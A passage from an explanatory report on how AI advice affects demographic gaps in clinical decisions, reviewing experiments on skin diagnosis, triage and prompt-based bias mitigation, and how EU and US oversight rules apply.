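It is less clear why accuracy would have this effect. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians adopt more wrong suggestions from a less accurate AI, particularly in difficult cases such as those involving dark skin. That probably explains only part of Groh's result. Wrong suggestions lowered the accuracy of primary care physicians' leading diagnoses by an average of 1.2 points on the photographs where they appeared. Even if the entire loss had fallen on dark skin, it would account for only about 1.6 points of the 5-point increase in the gap.

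Physicians' trust in the AI may explain more, though neither study tested this. Groh and colleagues did not tell participants how accurate the model was, but showed them the correct diagnosis after every photograph. When the two versions made the same prediction, primary care physicians changed their list of diagnoses in 61 percent of cases with the more accurate version and 54 percent with the less accurate one. A physician who has learned to trust the AI may accept a correct suggestion about dark skin without being able to confirm it. The same trust would be harmful if the model were often wrong about dark skin.

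The model's high accuracy in Xu's physician experiment was also partly due to the researchers choosing photographs so that about 79 percent of its predictions would be right. Its average accuracy on the four main diseases was only 48 percent, about the same as that of Groh's original model. If less accurate advice does widen the gap, the same model could widen it in a clinic, where nobody selects patients to raise its accuracy.

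### Which combinations researchers have tested

The table sorts the experiments on medical decisions by whether the clinicians had a gap without AI and whether the model had one. A model counts as even-handed if its advice was the same or about equally accurate for both groups. The table leaves out trials such as Jabbour's, whose planted errors were unrelated to race, sex or skin tone. Adam's experiment appears twice because it tested both a biased and an unbiased model.

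| | Even-handed model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinicians without a significant gap** | Adam and colleagues: no significant gap appeared | Adam and colleagues: a gap appeared with recommendations, but not with flags |
| **Clinicians with a gap** | Goh and colleagues: little change in a gap that favored the Black woman. Groh and colleagues: wider for primary care physicians, no significant change for dermatologists. Xu and colleagues: smaller for physicians, but not significantly | None of these experiments |

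None of these experiments gave biased advice to clinicians who already showed a measured gap between patients, so that cell is empty. Other researchers may have tested this combination, which is the one Rodman worries about. It could be common in practice, since models learn from what clinicians write and decide.

The other cells give only a rough idea of what would happen. If Groh's primary care physicians had used a model that was right about dark skin 48 percent of the time instead of 58, the gap would have been about 9 points instead of 8, given the acceptance rates estimated above. The model's bias would have made little difference because the physicians seldom acted on its correct suggestions about dark skin. Adam's clinicians, by contrast, readily followed biased recommendations. The effect of combining two biases may therefore depend heavily on how clinicians use the advice.

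Steering could add a further effect with language models, which the skin experiments could not include. Of the studies in which clinicians already had a gap, only Goh's used a language model's advice, and that gap favored the Black woman. The experiments in the table therefore don't show how a language model affects clinicians who treat a disadvantaged group worse. Centola's clinicians had such a gap, and it shrank after they received estimates from colleagues rather than AI.

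The clinicians in these experiments were not treating real patients. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* describes a study of 808 women eligible for statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Black women in the study had lower odds of reporting that they took a statin (odds ratio 0.53). A doctor's failure to prescribe the drug could cause such a gap, but so could its cost, poor access to a clinic or a patient's distrust of the advice. Better advice to doctors would directly address only the first cause, so much of the gap in treatment might remain even if an AI made doctors' decisions completely equal.

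## Changes to the tool and the workflow

A model's effect on clinicians' bias depends partly on its design. In the crisis-hotline experiment, a biased model produced a gap when it gave recommendations, but no significant gap when it only gave flags. In the skin studies, a more accurate model that performed about equally well on light and dark skin seemed less likely to widen the gap. Developers and hospitals can try to reduce the model's own gap, prevent it from steering clinicians, or change how clinicians accept its advice.

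### Telling the model to ignore irrelevant details

The easiest way to try to reduce a model's bias is to add a sentence to the prompt. *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?* (Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz, 2025) tested this on six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, using two epilepsy cases. Each case had two versions with the same medical facts. In the first case, a 32-year-old had had three episodes of falling, shaking and losing consciousness, and the correct diagnosis was epilepsy. The patient was either a male banker from Texas or an undocumented woman from Mexico in dirty clothes. In the second, a patient had a seizure despite taking medication, and the correct answer was to adjust the medication. That patient was either a male investment banker with a gold watch or an unemployed woman from Panama in tattered clothes.

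Each model answered each version twenty times, ten of them with an extra one-sentence instruction to think about the answer after removing all irrelevant facts.

| Question | Correct for the wealthy man | Correct for the poor woman | Gap in points, from unrounded figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, no instruction | 58% | 13% | 45 |
| Diagnosis, with instruction | 68% | 42% | 27 |
| Treatment, no instruction | 63% | 38% | 25 |
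| Treatment, with instruction | 67% | 58% | 8 |

With the instruction, the average share of correct answers rose from 36 to 55 percent for diagnosis and from 51 to 63 percent for treatment, mostly because the models did better when the patient was the poor woman.

However, two models produced nearly all of the improvement in the gap. With the instruction, Gemini 3 Pro's rate of correct diagnosis for the poor woman rose from 0 to 100 percent, and GPT-5.2's rose from 50 to 100 percent. For the other four models combined, the diagnosis gap fell only from 42.5 to 40 points, and the treatment gap rose from 12.5 to 15. Grok 4.1's rate of correct diagnosis for the man fell from 60 to 10 percent. Excluding the two best results after seeing the data exaggerates the contrast, but the average of six models may not apply to the particular model a hospital uses.

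The two versions also differed in sex, nationality, income and hygiene, so the study can't show which of these affected the models' answers. Some of them can matter medically. For example, functional seizures, which look like epileptic ones but don't come from abnormal electrical activity in the brain, are more common in women. The instruction leaves the model to determine which facts are irrelevant, so a model that wrongly treats poverty as a clue could keep doing so.

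Other prompt wordings can lead a model to bring in demographic details that the case doesn't include. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (Mardian and Liu, 2026) gave 47 models 500 medical questions and added a sentence asking for attention to equity. The share of answers that introduced an unstated characteristic, usually race or income, rose from 0.7 to 33.1 percent. Most of these additions were harmless remarks about populations, and overall accuracy fell only from 72.8 to 72.0 percent. But in 2.4 percent of answers, the addition changed the model's choice, almost always to a wrong one. In one example, a model that had correctly diagnosed a thyroid disease switched to another after weighing disease rates in "Black and Hispanic women", although the question didn't state the patient's race.

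Changing a model internally may reduce bias more than a prompt does. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) identified components linked to race inside a model and tested the effect of switching them off while the model invented patients with various conditions. Before any change, more than 85 percent of the invented patients were Black. A prompt against stereotypes reduced that share by about 18 percent, and switching off the components reduced it further. However, inventing patients is a different task from treating them, and a hospital can't make this change without access to the model's weights.

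### Removing identity from the prompt

A model can't respond to a patient's sex if nothing in the prompt reveals it. In their triage audit, Young and Matthews removed the name, age and sex from every record. In a separate run, they left the records intact and added a fairness instruction. The table gives the net changes against women per 1,000 pairs, calculated from the published rates. The share of ratings that matched the hospital staff's is in brackets.

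| Model | Full record | Name, age and sex removed | Fairness instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44 (36.4%) | 0 (31.5%) | 41 (34.3%) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17 (44.3%) | 0 (43.4%) | 6 (44.3%) |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 5 (37.4%) | 0 (35.4%) | −42 (31.1%) |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | −5 (35.0%) | −5 (32.8%) | 8 (30.6%) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | −18 (35.2%) | −3 (26.7%) | −10 (33.8%) |

Removing identity information eliminated the gap against women in the two models that had a clear one. Gemini's agreement with the staff fell by less than a point, and DeepSeek's fell by about five. The fairness instruction reduced Gemini's gap without lowering its agreement with the staff, but barely changed DeepSeek's gap. It also made GPT-4.1-Nano, which had been close to neutral, disadvantage men about as much as DeepSeek disadvantaged women.

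Asking the models to reason step by step gave even worse results. Agreement with the staff fell for all five, and Gemini put 93 percent of patients in the most urgent category. DeepSeek's net disadvantage to women roughly doubled, to 86 per 1,000 pairs. In their pain audit, Young and Matthews recommend that hospitals test each configuration they use, because the same change can help one model and harm another.

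Some of the lost accuracy probably comes from removing age, which is a real risk factor. A hospital could keep the age and remove only the name and sex. When Young and Matthews tried this, DeepSeek still tilted against women by 1.25 to 1, which they attribute to age. That result is hard to interpret, because the female and male versions of a record are identical once the name and sex are gone. The test compared each stripped record with the original, and the patient's sex had already influenced the original's rating.

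A patient's sex is sometimes necessary information, but the audit left out pregnancy and other conditions tied to one sex, so it doesn't measure the harm of hiding sex in those cases. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) found that language models predicted risks better when given patients' demographics. The improvement could come from real differences in disease rates or from crude shortcuts. When researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B only a patient's race, ethnicity or gender, it sometimes assigned a higher risk of diabetes to Black, Hispanic and Asian patients than to white ones. This pattern matches American averages but is weak evidence of an individual's risk.

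Removing race from written notes is harder than deleting a field, because models can infer it from the rest of the text. Given redacted notes about one Black and one white patient, the best models in *Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022) identified which was which 83 percent of the time at one hospital and 78 percent at another. The remaining clues included sickle cell anemia and diabetes, so hiding race completely would mean deleting diagnoses that a doctor needs to know about.

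Young and Matthews describe an alternative that keeps all the information by running each case as both a woman and a man and combining the answers. The stated sex then can't affect the result. But DeepSeek's two ratings would differ in 12 percent of cases, and the hospital would need a rule for combining them, such as using the more urgent rating. Using the more urgent rating would send some patients ahead of others who need care more.

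These changes affect only the language model's gap. In the model by Gillis and colleagues, advice that ignores the patient's group does not change a clinician's false belief about that group.

### Rewriting the patient's account

How a patient describes an illness can also affect a model's accuracy. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had a model retell 1,000 exam cases in the voices of a clinician and two kinds of patient, one worried about money and work and the other shaped by family and tradition. Twelve small open models answered 63.5 percent of the clinical versions correctly, compared with 54.6 and 53.1 percent of the patients' versions, respectively. In one case, a patient denied having hallucinations by saying, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", but most of the models chose a dementia known for them.

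Telling the models to ignore the patient's way of speaking narrowed the accuracy gap between the clinical and patients' versions by 14 percent, but only because the models got worse at the clinical versions. Having the model first rewrite the account as a clinical case worked better, cutting the gap from 9.8 to 4.7 points. Accuracy rose by 3.9 points on the patients' versions and fell by 1.2 on the clinical ones. Having the model fill in a fixed form instead of writing prose narrowed the gap about as much, but its answers were 7.1 points less accurate.

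Rewriting is also risky because the models sometimes invented plausible details. It suits a patient's own account, which usually contains the facts, better than a clinician's stigmatizing note, which may omit them.

### Keeping the clinician's opinion out of the model's answer

The simplest protection against steering is to have the model answer before it sees the clinician's view. Telling the model to work in this order isn't enough. *From Tool to Teammate*, the preprint of the trial by Everett and colleagues, quotes a prompt that told the model to complete its own analysis before considering the doctor's, but the model still often repeated the diagnoses of doctors who answered first. Software can enforce the order by sending the model only the patient's record and adding the doctor's opinion after it answers.

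Doctors in that trial took no longer when they saw the model's analysis first. They averaged 631 seconds per case, compared with 688 when they answered first, a difference that was not significant. They also made better decisions, but GPT-4 was more accurate than the doctors were without it, so relying on it usually helped.

If the clinician's opinion is already in the prompt, the software can add that the clinician is unsure. Lopez and colleagues put a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the clinician's list, told the model that the clinician was inexperienced, or did both. All three approaches restored the accuracy that GPT-5 had lost when given a misleading list. They also worked for Gemini 3 Flash and mostly worked for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all three models kept the benefit of a good list.

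A biased doctor may feel no doubt, so a system that waits for doctors to admit uncertainty would miss many of the cases that matter. Because the statement did no harm when the clinician was right, a hospital could add it automatically every time. But it did little to move the correct diagnosis to the top of the list for GPT-5 and Gemini, and a busy doctor may not read further down. GPT-5 also repeated 41 percent of the potentially fatal suggestions without any addition and between 37 and 52 percent with one, depending on the wording.

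Lopez and colleagues also tested running a case 20 times and keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. This cut the share of potentially fatal suggestions that models repeated from 32.1 to 5.3 percent, but it also removed about a fifth of the helpful ones.

However, majority voting could make demographic bias worse. Suppose a model recommends treatment in 60 percent of runs for a patient in group A and 40 percent for an identical patient in group B. The chance that a majority of 20 runs recommend treatment is about 76 percent for the first patient and 13 percent for the second. Voting removes random errors, but it would widen the gap from 20 to 63 percentage points.

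### Warnings beside the advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested warnings meant to influence whether physicians accept a language model's advice. The warnings raised physicians' scores by 7.6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). According to the trial's registry entry, three language models rated their confidence in each recommendation. A red light meant that their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant that it was above that but below 100 percent, and green meant that all three rated their confidence at 100 percent. One of the three was GPT-5.1, which also produced the advice the physicians were reading.

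If the warnings helped only in the three cases with planted errors, the benefit in those cases was about 15 points, roughly half of the estimated 28-point loss in the same group's earlier trial, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The overall score combines cases with good and bad advice, so it can't show whether a red or orange light ever led physicians to reject a correct recommendation.

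The planted errors were unrelated to the patients' race or sex. Language models can also share a demographic bias. In the headache experiment, models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all recommended the emergency room less often for young women than for young men. Three models that share a bias might all rate the same biased advice as safe.

In the earlier example, a model's errors lower physicians' scores by 2.8 points for group A and 5.6 for group B. If warnings halve the loss in both groups, the gap of 2.8 points halves too. But if the warnings help physicians recognize only the errors about group A, the losses are 1.4 and 5.6 points, and the gap grows to 4.2 even though physicians are more accurate on average.

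### Asking the clinician to answer first

Another way to influence how readily clinicians accept a model's advice is to have them record their own decision before they see it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) tested this with veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right, and found its advice less useful. The extra step did not lengthen the task.

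Xu and colleagues also compared the two orders. Their image model received only the photograph, so the physicians' answers could not influence it. Any effect of the order therefore had to come from how people used the advice. Primary care physicians' final accuracy was about the same in both orders. But when the AI's diagnosis came first with an explanation from a language model, the share of physicians who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points. Seeing the AI's diagnosis first also led to worse results when that diagnosis was wrong.

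*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with trainee teachers, explains why this could help or harm. Someone who has already worked out an answer can compare the advice with it, which makes errors easier to spot. But people also become committed to their answers and may resist correction. A doctor who has recorded "anxiety" for a woman with chest pain would have to contradict that entry to accept a warning about her heart.

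Whether answering first reduces bias therefore depends on whether the clinician or the model is more biased. Suppose a clinician has a gap of 10 points and gives the model's advice a weight of 0.4 when the advice comes first, but only 0.25 after committing to an answer. With an unbiased model, answering first leaves a gap of 7.5 points instead of 6, because more of the clinician's own bias remains. If the model has a gap of 20 points, the clinician takes on less of its bias by answering first, and the final gap is 12.5 points instead of 14.

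Clinicians who commit to a decision before seeing other opinions can still correct it. Centola's clinicians recorded a decision about the patient with chest pain before they saw their colleagues' estimates, and the gap that disadvantaged the Black woman still closed. No experiment described here has tested whether the gap between patient groups differs when clinicians decide before, rather than after, seeing a language model's output.

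### What oversight rules expect of clinicians

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. High-risk systems include emergency triage software and many medical devices that use AI, though a general chatbot that a doctor consults may not qualify. The Act originally set a start date of August 2027 for medical devices, and the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone it to August 2028.

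The Act requires developers to check their data for bias, in addition to requiring human oversight. But the evidence gives little reason to expect a clinician to catch what the developer missed. In the experiments with planted bias and errors, neither training nor a low opinion of the advice reliably stopped people from following it.

A clinician also sees too few comparable patients to notice most gaps. Suppose a model recommends treatment for 60 percent of patients in group A and 50 percent of equally sick patients in group B. Even with perfect records, a clinician would need about 390 patients from each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A hospital could get the same chance of detecting DeepSeek's triage gap by running about 480 pairs of records through the model before using it for patients.

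American rules put more of the responsibility on the hospital. A 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits healthcare providers that receive federal funds from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", which include AI and paper flowcharts. The rule gave providers until May 2025 to begin making reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination.

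This fits the evidence better, because a hospital can run tests that an individual clinician can't. But a search for tools that use race as an input could miss a model that infers race from a note, as the models Adam and Yang's group studied did. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to such a model, but the hospital might have no reason to test it. And if the hospital tested only the model, it would miss any bias that clinicians introduce by steering the model or accepting its advice unevenly.
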